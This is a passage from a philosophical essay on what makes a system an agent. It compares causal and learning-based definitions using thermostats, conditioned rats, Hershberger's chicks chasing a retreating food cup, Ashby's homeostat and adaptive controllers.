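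The definition can also be too strict. A man might be so sure that a switch warms the room that no evidence could persuade him otherwise. He presses it because he wants warmth and expects the switch to provide it, which is a reason in Dennett's sense. If he believed that the switch cooled the room, he would leave it alone. He fails the test for this switch because no information could make him believe that, but he is surely still an agent acting for a bad reason. The definition works best for systems that both act on expectations and revise them, but the argument from reasons supports requiring only the first.

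### One change or all of them

An agent does not have to adapt to every change. If the probability that the cheese is on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the advantage of going right falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Right is still the better choice, so the mouse has no reason to switch.

We could require a policy to change whenever a different one becomes better, which is roughly the assumption of optimal response, but no real animal or person would meet that requirement. The algorithm itself requires far less. It draws an arrow between two mechanisms if a single pair of settings makes any difference, and the conditions for a terminal edge likewise need only one pair of settings to which the policy responds. A system that adapted to one possible change and ignored many others could therefore have a decision and a utility, just as a person does.

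In a later forum post, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, again including Everitt, treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. They suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs after a change compared with before, and which changes in its environment and goals it can handle. They list eight dimensions of agency in all, including how many options a system has and how coherently it pursues a goal over time. They rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat.

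This ranking places the thermostat low rather than excluding it. A thermostat with a fixed rule would presumably score zero on adaptation, so its place must come from other dimensions, such as having at least two options and some influence on the room. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier definition, under which a system that does not adapt is not an agent. It fits better with the view that adaptation is one important part of agency.

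Adapting to a wide range of changes also requires knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that if an agent performs nearly as well as possible across a large set of known changes to its environment, its policy must contain an approximate causal model of that environment. The model is exact if the agent always performs optimally. Their proof covers only tasks such as classification, where the decision does not affect the surroundings that determine its payoff, so it doesn't yet apply to heaters, though they expect that it can be extended. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that can achieve many different goals in one unchanging environment. They imagine an agent choosing between two goals: that an action produces a certain result at most r times in n attempts, or more than r times.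 The value of r at which the agent's preference changes reveals roughly how likely it takes the result to be. If the agent is optimal and can handle sequences of 101 sub-goals, the error in this estimate is at most about 0.07 for a result with a true probability of one half. But an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain such a model. Richens and colleagues also conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals, and they caution that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents, and Goyal and yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, extend it to agents that observe only part of their environment. These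 theorems concern robust or versatile systems, and a device that adapts to just one change could pass the causal test with very little knowledge.

### Dividing the variables

Applying the definition requires separating a system's policy from the information that the policy takes in. Ryan Carey raised this problem in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' forum post announcing their work. He agreed that the definition works well on graphs that already separate mechanisms from object-level variables, but physical systems aren't labelled this way, so someone has to decide what counts as the policy and which of the things that shape it represent the effects of the system's actions. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and thought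 the definition mainly showed how hard it is to identify agents.

Everitt agreed that the method relies on such a division, but argued that repetition provides a natural one, in which whatever varies within a round is object-level and whatever governs all the rounds is a mechanism. The paper's example is an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its rule for choosing in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first. If we leave that choice and reward out of the graph, an arrow remains from the mechanism of the reward to the rule for choosing. We can then merge the two rounds, so that each mechanism appears only once.

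Everitt replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He was interested in a further category of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. An ant would probably not quite qualify, but a human would, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

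Repetition settles most of Carey's question for the mouse, where each trial has a clear beginning and end, but less of it for a thermostat that runs all winter. If a round is a single reading, then a thermostat with a dead zone stores one fact between rounds, which is whether the heater was last on. If someone counted this fact as part of its rule, the thermostat would have one rule after the heater has been on and a slightly different one after it has been off, and a reversed heater would keep it on the first rule. That could look like a policy that responds to what the heater does. The test for a terminal edge should still reject it, because the stored fact would follow the room's temperature even if the heater had no effect on the room. But the line between a policy and its inputs can be a matter of choice even in a device this simple.

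Roman Leventov, another commenter on the post by Kenton and colleagues, objected that people can change their policy after a single event. A child who touches a hot stove once may never do it again. Here a one-off event alters a mechanism, so the distinction between lasting changes, which a system can adjust to, and momentary ones, which it can't, no longer holds. Leventov also argued that a mechanism nobody can intervene on exists only in the modeller's imagination. This is a serious problem for the evolution of reflexes, but not for the thermostat, which anyone can test with a screwdriver and an air conditioner. Everitt conceded that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment, and said the experiments are valuable mainly because someone could run them in principle, which makes arguments about agency more precise.

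Leventov would have preferred the word "consequentialist" to "agent", because most readers already have their own idea of what an agent is. Few people would object to saying that a thermostat is not a consequentialist, since its rule does not depend on the consequences of following it. But the definition would then only identify systems whose policies depend on consequences, and anyone who wanted to draw the boundary of agency in the same place would have to argue for that separately.

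## Learning from consequences: Dretske and the animal experiments

Fred Dretske, a philosopher of mind, argued separately for a boundary close to this one. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he tried to explain how what a thought is about can affect what a body does, and he concluded that this requires learning. A later essay, "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), applies the idea to agency. Dretske's criterion concerns how a system acquired the rule it now follows, whereas the causal definition depends on how that rule would change in other conditions.

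### Why Fred went to the kitchen

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, set out the problem with an example from Dretske. Fred walks to the kitchen because he is thirsty and thinks there is a beer in the fridge. He also walks there because electrical impulses make his muscles contract. A complete biology would explain every contraction, which seems to leave nothing for his reasons to explain.

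Dretske replies that there are two things to explain. He defines behaviour as a process in which an inner state C causes a movement M. (If someone lifts a rat's paw, the rat has done nothing, because the cause lies outside it.) A triggering cause sets this process off, and a structuring cause explains why C leads to M instead of some other movement. Suppose a friend's garage door opens as the day gets warmer. The triggering cause is the heat, which bent the metal strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit and starting the door's motor. The structuring cause is whatever led the friend to connect a thermostat to the door, perhaps wanting to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) gives another example, in which moving a computer's mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring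 causes.

Biology can explain the triggering causes of Fred's walk. Dretske looks for Fred's reasons among the structuring causes, which requires a basic notion of meaning. One state indicates another if the two are reliably correlated. For example, a wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew quickly in its fifth year, and in a dry region it may also indicate that the year was wet. A state represents something if its function is to indicate that thing, and because a state can fail at its function, a representation can be wrong.

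The argument then runs as follows:

1. A movement is an action only if a thought causes it, and does so because of what the thought is about.
2. What an inner state is about can play this part only by explaining why the state leads to that movement.
3. In a thermostat, the bend of the strip indicates the temperature, and this is why the strip operates the heater's switch. But it is the reason only because an engineer knew about the correlation and made use of it.
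4. When a rat learns to press a lever for food while a light is on, an inner state that indicates the light comes to cause pressing. It does so because pressing brought food when the light was on. Nobody wired the state to the paw.
5. So the rat's own history gives the meaning of its inner state a part in explaining what it does, and the rat acts. The thermostat does not.

Dretske identifies the rat's desire for food with the rat's tendency to form such links when a movement brings food.

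Dretske had an independent reason for the third step, which excludes the thermostat. He wanted to explain how meaning can affect behaviour, and an explanation that relies on an engineer's beliefs and goals assumes what it should explain. This only shows that the thermostat is a poor starting point for a theory of the mind. Someone could accept this and still think that a device can act on a meaning it got from its maker.

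### Unlearned behaviour

The flowers of the scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske discusses in the 1999 essay, change colour at the height of summer. The plant must contain some state that is correlated with the season and causes the change. No engineer connected that state to the change, so the third step does not exclude the plant. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reports that Dennett objected to Dretske on this point, asking why learning has to make the connection when evolution or design can make it as well.

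One reply, which Butlin finds simple but unsatisfying, is that plants and simple artefacts would otherwise count as agents. Its only support is the verdict that they are not agents. He thinks a better reply might start from autonomy, meaning some independence from the information that went into a system's initial form. But he concedes that a full defence needs more, and grants Dretske the requirement so that he can discuss something else.

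A defender could add that learning changes the connections inside one individual as a result of what that individual's own states indicated. Natural selection only affected which gilias left descendants, and each plant grew its connections from the genes it inherited. This is a real difference between a rat and a flower, and one could describe it without mentioning thermostats. It is harder to say whether the difference matters for agency, because Dennett could ask why an agent's connections have to come from its own learning.

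Some explanations of animal behaviour treat unlearned responses as meaningful. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* argues that a sensory state can function as a representation even if its only job is to connect one input with one output. It proposes testing this by interfering with the information a state carries while leaving its causal role unchanged. We can try this on a thermostat by moving it to the porch. The strip still operates the switch, but its bend now carries little information about the living room, which soon becomes too hot or too cold. By this test, the information in the strip was helping to control the temperature, regardless of who put it there.

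### A person five minutes old

Because Dretske's criterion concerns the past, two systems that are exactly alike today can differ in whether they act. Philosophers often illustrate this with the "swampman", a perfect replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. It would walk to the fridge just as Fred does, but its inner states did not get their effects through learning, so by Dretske's conditions the walk would not be an action. Butlin thinks this is correct.

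Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, uses a similar case as an objection. If you became convinced that someone, perhaps you yourself, had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain what that person did by their reasons, without feeling that you first had to look into their history. The case is more persuasive in the first person, because few people who learned that they were five minutes old would conclude that they had not yet done anything.

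The causal definition implies the opposite of Dretske's here. If we told the replica that a switch now cooled the room, it would stop using the switch for warmth, so its policy does depend on what its actions do. It would also begin to learn at once, so more and more of its movements would meet Dretske's conditions as the day went on. Yet its first and tenth trips to the fridge might seem equally deliberate to the replica.

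Ludwig does not rely on this intuition, and two of his other objections concern the argument's structure. The first is that beliefs do not have fixed effects. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may insult you back, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. But conditioning links an inner state to a particular kind of movement. If the state later causes a different kind of movement, the learning does not explain why. Dretske could say that learning gives a belief a flexible role instead of a single effect, but Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could produce a role that depends on the content of so many other states.

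The other objection is that a state's meaning comes too late to explain why the state causes a movement. On Dretske's account, a state gets its function, and therefore its meaning, by coming to cause the movement. The earlier correlation, such as the one between the rat's inner state and the light, explains why the state causes the movement.

Dretske's proposal can survive the timing objection as a criterion for agency if we require only that correlations in a system's own past explain its present connections, which is still true of the rat and false of the thermostat. But then the claim that meaning itself explains behaviour no longer supports the criterion. Lockery and Stich reach a similarly restricted view. They find that Dretske's account fits well with what neuroscientists know about conditioning and is useful for animal psychology, but misses necessary features of human thought.

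### Learning that depends on what an action does

Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at the sound of a bell because meat powder followed it. An inner state that indicated the bell came to cause salivation, partly because of what it indicated, which seems to be all Dretske requires. But the meat came whether or not the dog salivated. Lockery and Stich treat this as the main difference between Pavlov's procedure, called classical conditioning, and the operant conditioning of the rat, where the food depends on the press. Dretske's conditions therefore require learning, but not from the consequences of one's own behavior.

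Butlin makes much the same complaint using AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, the network gave each category a probability for an image, and an algorithm then adjusted the network's parameters to make the correct label more likely next time. Some pattern of activity inside the network comes to be correlated with pictures of pandas, and training makes that pattern produce the answer "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but Butlin thinks it performs a function, as a heart does, without pursuing a goal.

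This training is called supervised learning, because the feedback gives the correct answer for each input. In reinforcement learning, a system gets only a reward, which may be zero, and its output affects what input it receives next. Butlin's example is DQN, a network from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it corrects the estimate by some fraction of the error

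R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action that looks best there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a character in a game opens a door, which earns nothing, and then picks up a coin worth 10 points, which ends the game. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the system corrects each estimate by half the error. In the first game, opening the door produces an error of 0. Picking up the coin produces an error of 10, so its estimate rises to 5. In the second game, opening the door produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The system now assigns a positive value to opening the door because doing so leads to the coin.

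AlexNet could not learn anything like this, because its answers had no effect on which picture came next and its training algorithm would not have used such an effect. Butlin proposes that an entity is an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively as a result of a process that includes learning, and this process is sensitive to instrumental value. Being sensitive to instrumental value means that the process uses information about how outputs lead to new inputs, and that it promotes a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole series of interactions.

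An ordinary thermostat fails because it has learned nothing, even though its outputs affect its later readings. A robot programmed to move efficiently through one maze fails for the same reason. Butlin also excludes a planner that works out the best actions from a model its programmer supplied, which would rule out the thermostat with two stored forecasts. A network trained by supervised learning to copy DQN's moves would play the same game in the same way, but it is not an agent either, because its training rewarded accurate copying regardless of where a move led.

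One of Butlin's exclusions is hard to reconcile with Dretske's rat. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses among several options and must learn which gives the most reward, and its choices don't change the situation it faces next. Butlin says that systems for solving such problems are generally not agents, because their choices have no effects on later inputs that they could exploit. But if we describe the rat's task as "press or don't press when the light is on", its presses don't affect when the light next comes on, so the rat seems to face a bandit problem too. A finer description would solve this, because the rat has to walk to the lever, press it and go to the food, and each movement changes what it can do next. Whether the rat's learning is of the right kind may then depend on how finely we describe its behaviour.

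Butlin argues that, by his criterion, a language model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, because its predictions during training do not affect the text it sees next. Language models are trained this way at first, but developers now also train them by reinforcement on long tasks in which each step changes what the model sees next. This later training has the structure that Butlin's criterion requires.

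### Reasons for requiring a history

Butlin defends the appeal to the past by appealing to standards of success. A heart can malfunction, whereas a glacier cannot do well or badly at anything. According to one mainstream theory in the philosophy of biology, hearts can malfunction because they were naturally selected for pumping blood. Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. A leak in a gas hose might persist because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin follows other philosophers in counting both selection and learning from feedback as sources of functions. He then argues that only learning like DQN's gives a whole system a goal, since we can explain the system's outputs by their contribution to reward over time.

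This is an independent reason to care how a system got its policy. But it supports requiring some suitable history more strongly than it supports requiring learning. The thermostat's history also provides standards of success, and by those standards a thermostat that lets the house freeze is defective.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, allows for several forms of agency. He argues that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead using a model of their environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Internal search is therefore again a criterion, here for a more demanding form of agency.

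*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead requires that an agent already have the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. The swampman would have this ability from its first moment. Some of Butlin's minimal agents would presumably lack it. For example, a learner that uses Monte Carlo control plays many complete games, records the total reward that followed each action in each situation, and comes to choose the actions with the highest averages. Butlin counts such a learner as an agent, although it never represents what situation an action will lead to. The thermostat with two forecasts does represent this, so it might qualify under the 2026 definition even though it has learned nothing.

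### Thermostats with their makers

Kenton and colleagues use a system's origin differently. They count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it, in this case its design. Similarly, a policy that was learned through reinforcement learning and no longer changes is generally not an agent by their definition, but the system that includes the training process is. Butlin does consider such a policy an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning.

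A system qualifies as an agent very easily if we include the process that created it. If bottles had wider necks, the designer of the bottle cap would have made a wider cap, so by the same argument the cap and its designer together are an agent. The same is true of a doorstop or a spoon and its designer. It is even true of the rock in the pipe if a plumber chose it for its size, though not if it rolled in by itself. The cap alone is still not an agent, because the designer does all the adapting.

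This is not a serious problem for the definition, which requires only that we say which system we are testing. But we learn little about thermostats in particular from the claim that "the thermostat with its creation process is an agent". The claim does show where to look for the goal, because we have to study the makers to learn why a device reliably produces some effect and what they would change if it stopped. Kenton and colleagues likewise hold that anyone looking for goal-directed behaviour will often have to count a system's origins as part of the agent.

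The timing of the change matters for the same reason. If someone reverses a heater in a house built fifty years ago, the thermostat's designer may be dead, and the thermostat and its designer together will do nothing about it. They count as an agent only if we imagine that the designer knew about the reversal before building the device. The combined system is adaptive only while the thermostat is being designed.

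Living things are harder, because their creation process contains no generally recognised agent. In his replies about spinal reflexes and ants, Everitt treats a reflex as reflecting a decision by evolution, which commits him to counting evolution as part of an agent. Dretske would say that the reflex is not an action, because its cause lies in the history of the species and not in the animal's learning. Everitt's further category of "proper agents", which can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, is closer to Dretske's view than the original definition. But proper agents need only be able to adapt, whereas Dretske requires that they have already learned.

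### Spoiled food and free food

Psychologists similarly ask whether a rat that presses a lever for food does so because it expects and wants food, or only because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. Dretske's conditions do not distinguish these cases, since learning produced the connection in both.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested this in 1981 by making the food unattractive, a procedure called outcome devaluation. Rats earned one kind of pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind for free. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the earned pellets and others ill after they ate the free ones, so each group learned to avoid one kind. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced pellets. Rats that had learned to avoid the earned pellets pressed less than the others.

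The pellets had to be withheld in the last stage because otherwise the rats could have learned from fresh experience that pressing the lever now led to something nasty. Without that experience, they must have combined two things they had learned separately: what the lever used to produce and what that food was now worth to them. A system that only stores values, as DQN does, could not combine them. If the coin in the earlier example became worthless, the system's estimate for opening the door would stay at 2.25 until it had gone through the door again and received no reward for the coin.

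In contingency degradation, experimenters give the same food for free so often that it is no more likely to arrive when the rat presses than when it doesn't. If the rat presses because pressing makes food more likely, it should now press less, and rats often do. Devaluation changes which outcomes are worth having, while contingency degradation changes how the action affects the outcome. Both kinds of change appear in the example of the mouse on ice.

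Adams reported in 1982 that long training could remove the effect of devaluation. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less once the pellets had become unattractive, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Psychologists took this to show that practice turns goal-directed actions into habits. The finding is less reliable than textbooks suggest. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce the same change in people through extended training. Rats that use two different actions to earn two different foods can also remain sensitive to devaluation after long training.

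A habit in this sense can fail the devaluation test and still pass the causal one. It looks rather like a thermostat's rule, since it continues after the reason for it has gone, but the heavily trained rat would stop once it had tried the bad pellets again. The causal test gives the rat that chance, because the experimenter records the rule only after repeated trials. Butlin's criterion does not exclude habits either, and he says it is not meant to distinguish goal-directed from habitual behaviour in the psychologists' sense.

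### The retreating food cup

Contingency degradation removes the effect of an action, whereas Hershberger (1986) reversed that effect in *An approach through the looking-glass*. He tested 40 hungry chicks, first trained at four days old to eat from a particular cup, in a narrow runway 2.44 metres long. Photocells followed each chick's shadow, and motor-driven pulleys moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For half of the chicks the cup moved twice as far as they did, and for the rest it moved half as far.

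If a chick is a distance d from the cup and takes a step of length x toward it, the new distance is

d − x + 2x = d + x when the cup moves twice as far, and
d − x + x/2 = d − x/2 when it moves half as far.

The second kind of chick only has to walk further than usual. The first kind drives the cup away by approaching it, and can reach it only by walking away from it, so that the cup catches up from behind. Hershberger took his title from Lewis Carroll's looking-glass world, where Alice has to walk away from things to reach them.

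In each group of 20 chicks, half saw only the cup move, while the rest saw everything in view move with it. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with one minute to reach the cup in each trial. The chicks began 7.6 centimetres from the cup and started from further away after four successes in a row. They then had ten final trials in which neither the cup nor the surroundings moved.

| What moved | How far it moved | Success in the main trials | Success when nothing moved |
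|---|---|---|---|
| Everything visible | Twice as far as the chick | 22% | 97% |
| Everything visible | Half as far | 94% | 96% |
| Only the cup | Twice as far | 35% | 100% |
| Only the cup | Half as far | 99% | 100% |

Chicks in the reversed conditions were quick and motivated, and some ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. Chicks in the other conditions managed well with a moving cup, so its strangeness was not the main problem. Five of the ten chicks whose whole surroundings moved twice as far never got past the first starting position, and they averaged less than one success a day.

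The reversed-heater test has the same structure as Hershberger's chick experiment. A thermostat responds to a gap between the room temperature and the set point by running the heater, and a chick responds to a gap between itself and the food by walking toward it. In both cases the experimenter reverses the response's effect on the gap without changing the system itself. The response then widens the gap, which produces more of the same response. The reversal also lasts, so it is a mechanism intervention, and 100 trials gave the chicks plenty of opportunity to adjust. Hershberger altered the surroundings, as the causal test requires, whereas most earlier studies of reversed feedback had altered the animals, mechanically or by surgery, or had looked at reflexes.

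The chicks did not all behave like thermostats. One chick whose whole surroundings moved succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials. It stopped looking at the cup, stretched its neck up and stepped sideways until a piece of shiny tape on the wall above the cup was directly in front of it, and then lowered its head to eat. If it lowered its head too early or too late, it chased the cup away like the others, but it soon gave up and went back to sidestepping. At first, most of the chicks for which only the cup moved also learned a solution, walking to a piece of tape that marked where they and the cup would meet. Then they began to turn toward the food too soon, and by the ninth day they were doing worse than the chicks whose whole surroundings moved.

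Hershberger concludes that even the best chicks had reorganised their task and not themselves. The approach response stayed the same, and the successful chick found a way to avoid using it. The result of the causal test therefore depends on whether we apply it to the animal or to one of its responses. The approach response alone fails, as a thermostat does, but at least one chick passes, since its way of getting food changed because its movements had different effects.

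These experiments count against the suspicion that someone devised the reversed heater just to exclude thermostats. Hershberger's experiment, from a 1962 doctoral thesis, tested a theory about animals, so the reversal has a scientific use that does not depend on any dispute about whether devices are agents. The reversal also doesn't neatly separate agents from non-agents, because most of the chicks do badly on it and hardly anyone would deny that a hungry chick is an agent.

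But Hershberger draws almost the opposite conclusion from such failures. He was testing William Powers's theory that organisms carry out their intentions by negative feedback, the same principle a thermostat uses. On this theory, the chick intends to see the cup grow larger as it gets nearer, and its muscles automatically work to bring that about. Reversing the feedback should disable such an animal, and when it did, Hershberger took this as evidence of how the chick's intentions work. Under the causal definition, a policy that stays the same when its effects are reversed is a sign that no agent chose it, whereas Hershberger holds that the chick running after a retreating cup is still trying to reach it.

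## Simple controllers that rewrite their own rule

Many of Hershberger's chicks never learned to cope with a food cup that moved away when they approached it. A thermostat with one extra bit of memory can adapt to a reversed heater in a few minutes, so adaptation may be a much easier test of agency to pass than it sounds.

### One extra bit

Suppose a thermostat controls a drive that moves a room's temperature up or down by one degree a minute. Its normal rule is to send the command "up" when the room is below the target and "down" when it is above. The extra bit determines whether the device follows this rule or the reverse one. If the gap between the room and the target has grown for two minutes in a row, the device switches the bit. (It also has to remember the last gap to tell that the gap has grown, so "one bit" is slightly generous.)

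Let the target be 20 degrees and the starting temperature 17, and suppose someone has connected the drive backwards.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit thermostat | 17 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Fixed thermostat | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

The bit switches after two minutes, and the room reaches the target five minutes later. The fixed thermostat just keeps cooling. If an engineer corrects the wiring, the bit will switch back soon after the room next drifts off target. So the device's policy changes when its actions have different effects, which is all that the informal version of the causal definition requires. (This counts the bit as part of the policy, although one could also describe the device as following a single larger rule that never changes.)

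### An open window and a dead drive

A growing gap doesn't always mean that the bit is wrong. Let b be the effect of the command "up" on the temperature: 1 for a normal drive, −1 for a reversed one and 0 for a dead one. Let s be the bit, with 1 for the normal rule and −1 for the reverse, and let d be the change per minute from everything else, such as the weather. While the room is below the target, its temperature changes each minute by

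sb + d.

If the drive works and d is between −1 and 1, the gap grows only when the bit is wrong, so the device switches rules only when it should. Suppose instead that the drive works and the bit is right, but an open window cools the room by 2 degrees a minute. Starting from 17, the room falls to 16 and then 15, and the device switches to the wrong rule. Two minutes later the room is at 9, whereas with an ordinary thermostat and the same drive it would be at 13.

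The formal definition requires a decision rule to stop responding once the system's actions have no effect. With a dead drive, b is 0 and only d is left. The bit never switches in a room that stays at 17, but it switches every two minutes indefinitely in one that cools by a degree a minute. The rule therefore still responds to the room's behaviour, even though its commands do nothing. The device passes only if the experimenter never lets the gap grow for two minutes while the drive is dead. In their proof, Kenton and colleagues let the experimenter impose any deterministic behaviour on the room, including steady cooling, so the one-bit thermostat fails the full test.

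This result is reasonable, since the device can't distinguish a reversed drive from a cold day. But the standard is strict, because many people in a cold room with a broken heater would try the switch both ways, and they are surely agents.

A small change also repairs the device. Once an hour, it sends "up" for one minute and "down" for the next, and compares the two changes in temperature. These are b + d and −b + d, so a steady d cancels out and the difference is 2b. The device picks the normal rule if the difference is positive and the reverse rule if it is negative, and leaves the bit unchanged if it is zero. A dead drive now never makes it switch, however fast the room is cooling, as long as the cooling is steady. An erratic draught could still cause a wrong switch, though averaging over several pairs of minutes would make this rarer. Under steady conditions, then, a thermostat this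 simple satisfies both the slogan and the formal test.

### The homeostat

Engineers built self-correcting machines of this sort long before anyone proposed the causal definition. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes one, the homeostat, which was meant to show how a mechanism could adapt as a nervous system does. Each of its four units has a pivoted magnet on top and sends the others a current proportional to how far its magnet has turned from the centre. These currents push the other magnets. The strength and direction of the connections determine whether the magnets settle at the centre or swing further and further away.

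A stepping switch in each unit sets some of these connections. Each switch has 25 positions, so the four together offer 390,625 combinations. When a magnet turns about 45 degrees from the centre, its unit's switch moves to the next position, and it keeps moving every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back. Ashby took the values for the positions from a table of random numbers, so the next position isn't chosen to be better than the last. The machine stops changing when it happens to reach a combination that keeps the magnets near the centre.

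In one test, Ashby twice reversed the connection between the output and input of a single unit that acted on itself. After the first reversal, the next position of the switch happened to be stable. After the second, the switch moved through three unstable positions before reaching a stable one. He also compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot whose connections to the ailerons had been reversed. The pilot would make every roll worse until the aircraft crashed, while a homeostat in its place would do so only until the roll was large enough to start the switches moving. This example has the same structure as the reversed-heater test, which came seventy years later, but Ashby used it to explain adaptation, not to decide what counts as an agent.

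The homeostat has the same weakness as the one-bit thermostat. Its switches respond to a magnet's position, whatever put the magnet there. Ashby used this to train the machine. Whenever one magnet followed another in a direction he had forbidden, he pushed a third to an extreme position, and after two such pushes the machine gave the response he wanted. But the switches would have moved in the same way if he had pushed the magnet regardless of what the machine did, so they would still respond to outside pushes if the machine's outputs had no effect.

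### Steering without knowing which way

A third device comes from mathematics. In the early 1980s the control theorist A. S. Morse considered systems of the form

dx/dt = ax + bu,

where x can be the gap between a room and its target, u is the controller's output, a determines whether the gap grows or shrinks by itself, and b is the effect of the output. The controller knows neither a nor b, not even whether b is positive or negative. Morse conjectured that no smooth controller could bring x to zero in every such system, and Nussbaum (1983), in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control*, proved him wrong. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, give a simple controller of Nussbaum's type:

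u = N(k)x, dk/dt = x², N(k) = k² cos k.

The number k can only rise, and it rises fastest when the gap is large. As k rises, N(k) swings between positive and negative values, further each time. If N(k) has the wrong sign, the gap grows, which pushes k toward values where the sign is right. Once the sign is right and the push is strong enough, the gap closes, and k and N(k) stop changing.

The proof that this always works is short. The rate of change of x² is 2(a + bN(k))x², and x² is also the rate at which k rises. Integrating from the start, where k = k₀ and x = x₀, gives

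x² = x₀² + 2b × (the integral of N from k₀ to k) + 2a(k − k₀).

Because the swings of N keep growing, its integral reaches positive and negative values that outweigh every other term. If k rose forever, the right-hand side would become negative at some point, whatever the sign of b. A square can't be negative, so k must level off, which it can do only if x goes to zero.

When a room starts 3 degrees from its target, with a = 0 and k initially 0, the same equations produce opposite rules for opposite drives. If b = 1, the gap hardly grows before it closes, and k settles at about 2.95, where N(k) is about −8.5. If b = −1, the gap first reaches about 7 degrees, and k settles at about 6.07, where N(k) is about +36.

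Berger and colleagues set aside the case b = 0, in which the controller has no influence, as having no practical or mathematical interest, but it is the decisive case for the causal definition. If a is also 0, the gap stays at 3 degrees, k rises steadily, and the controller keeps reversing itself forever. If a is −1, the gap closes by itself and k stops at 4.5. The rule depends on a even though the output has no effect, so this controller fails the formal test too.

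Even when the controller's output has an effect, noise can make it switch from pushing the right way to pushing the wrong way. Because x² is never negative, a small persistent disturbance keeps raising k until N(k) changes sign. Helmke and Prätzel-Wolters (1987) found that this problem disappears if k follows x instead of x², since positive and negative disturbances can then cancel out.

### Accept them or ask for more

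Anyone who excludes the ordinary thermostat because it can't adapt must either accept that simple controllers which rewrite their own rule are agents, at least once their designers have fixed their trouble with disturbances, or add another condition for agency.

One can consistently accept these controllers as agents. Kenton and colleagues contrast their definition with one by Richard Ngo, which requires self-awareness, planning and four other properties, and they describe Ngo's systems as agents in a much stronger sense than theirs. Ashby's comparison of the homeostat with *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal, also makes the controllers easier to accept. When the biologist Jennings let carmine grains drift onto *Stentor*, it bent away, then reversed the water current, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam off. Like the homeostat, it went from one response to another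 until something worked, so someone who counts *Stentor* as an agent has little reason to exclude the machine. However, the boundary of agency would then fall between two thermostats that differ by a bit, a timer and a subtraction, which is a much smaller difference than most people who want to exclude the thermostat have in mind.

A further condition could be breadth, the range of changes a system can handle. Requiring a system to handle at least two kinds of change would exclude the one-bit thermostat. But Nussbaum's controller handles every value of a and every nonzero value of b, and the homeostat coped with a complication that Ashby thought of only after he had built it. He joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, and the machine found new settings that were stable with the fibre in place.

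The result also depends on which changes we count. If we count only reversals, the one-bit thermostat does better than most of the chicks whose cup moved twice as far as they did, but the chicks would do better on almost any other list. We also can't measure breadth by how often a rule changes. When Ashby kept reversing one of the homeostat's connections, the machine eventually reached a setting that was stable either way and stopped changing. *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2025) constructs a system in which a feedback rule and its reverse both succeed, so a controller there would not need to switch.

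A speed requirement would exclude the wrong things, because a time limit would rule out evolution and slow learners long before these devices. The one-bit thermostat needs two minutes and the homeostat a few seconds per attempt, while Hershberger's chicks had ten days. A requirement for both speed and breadth would be harder for the homeostat to meet, as Ashby himself pointed out. Suppose one setting in ten is stable in any given environment, and the machine takes a second on average to find one. Finding a single setting that is stable in three environments would then take about a minute and a half, and finding one that is stable in twenty would take over three billion centuries. This is a good reason to doubt that random resetting explains much of what animals do, but Nussbaum's controller doesn't search at random and would still meet the requirement.

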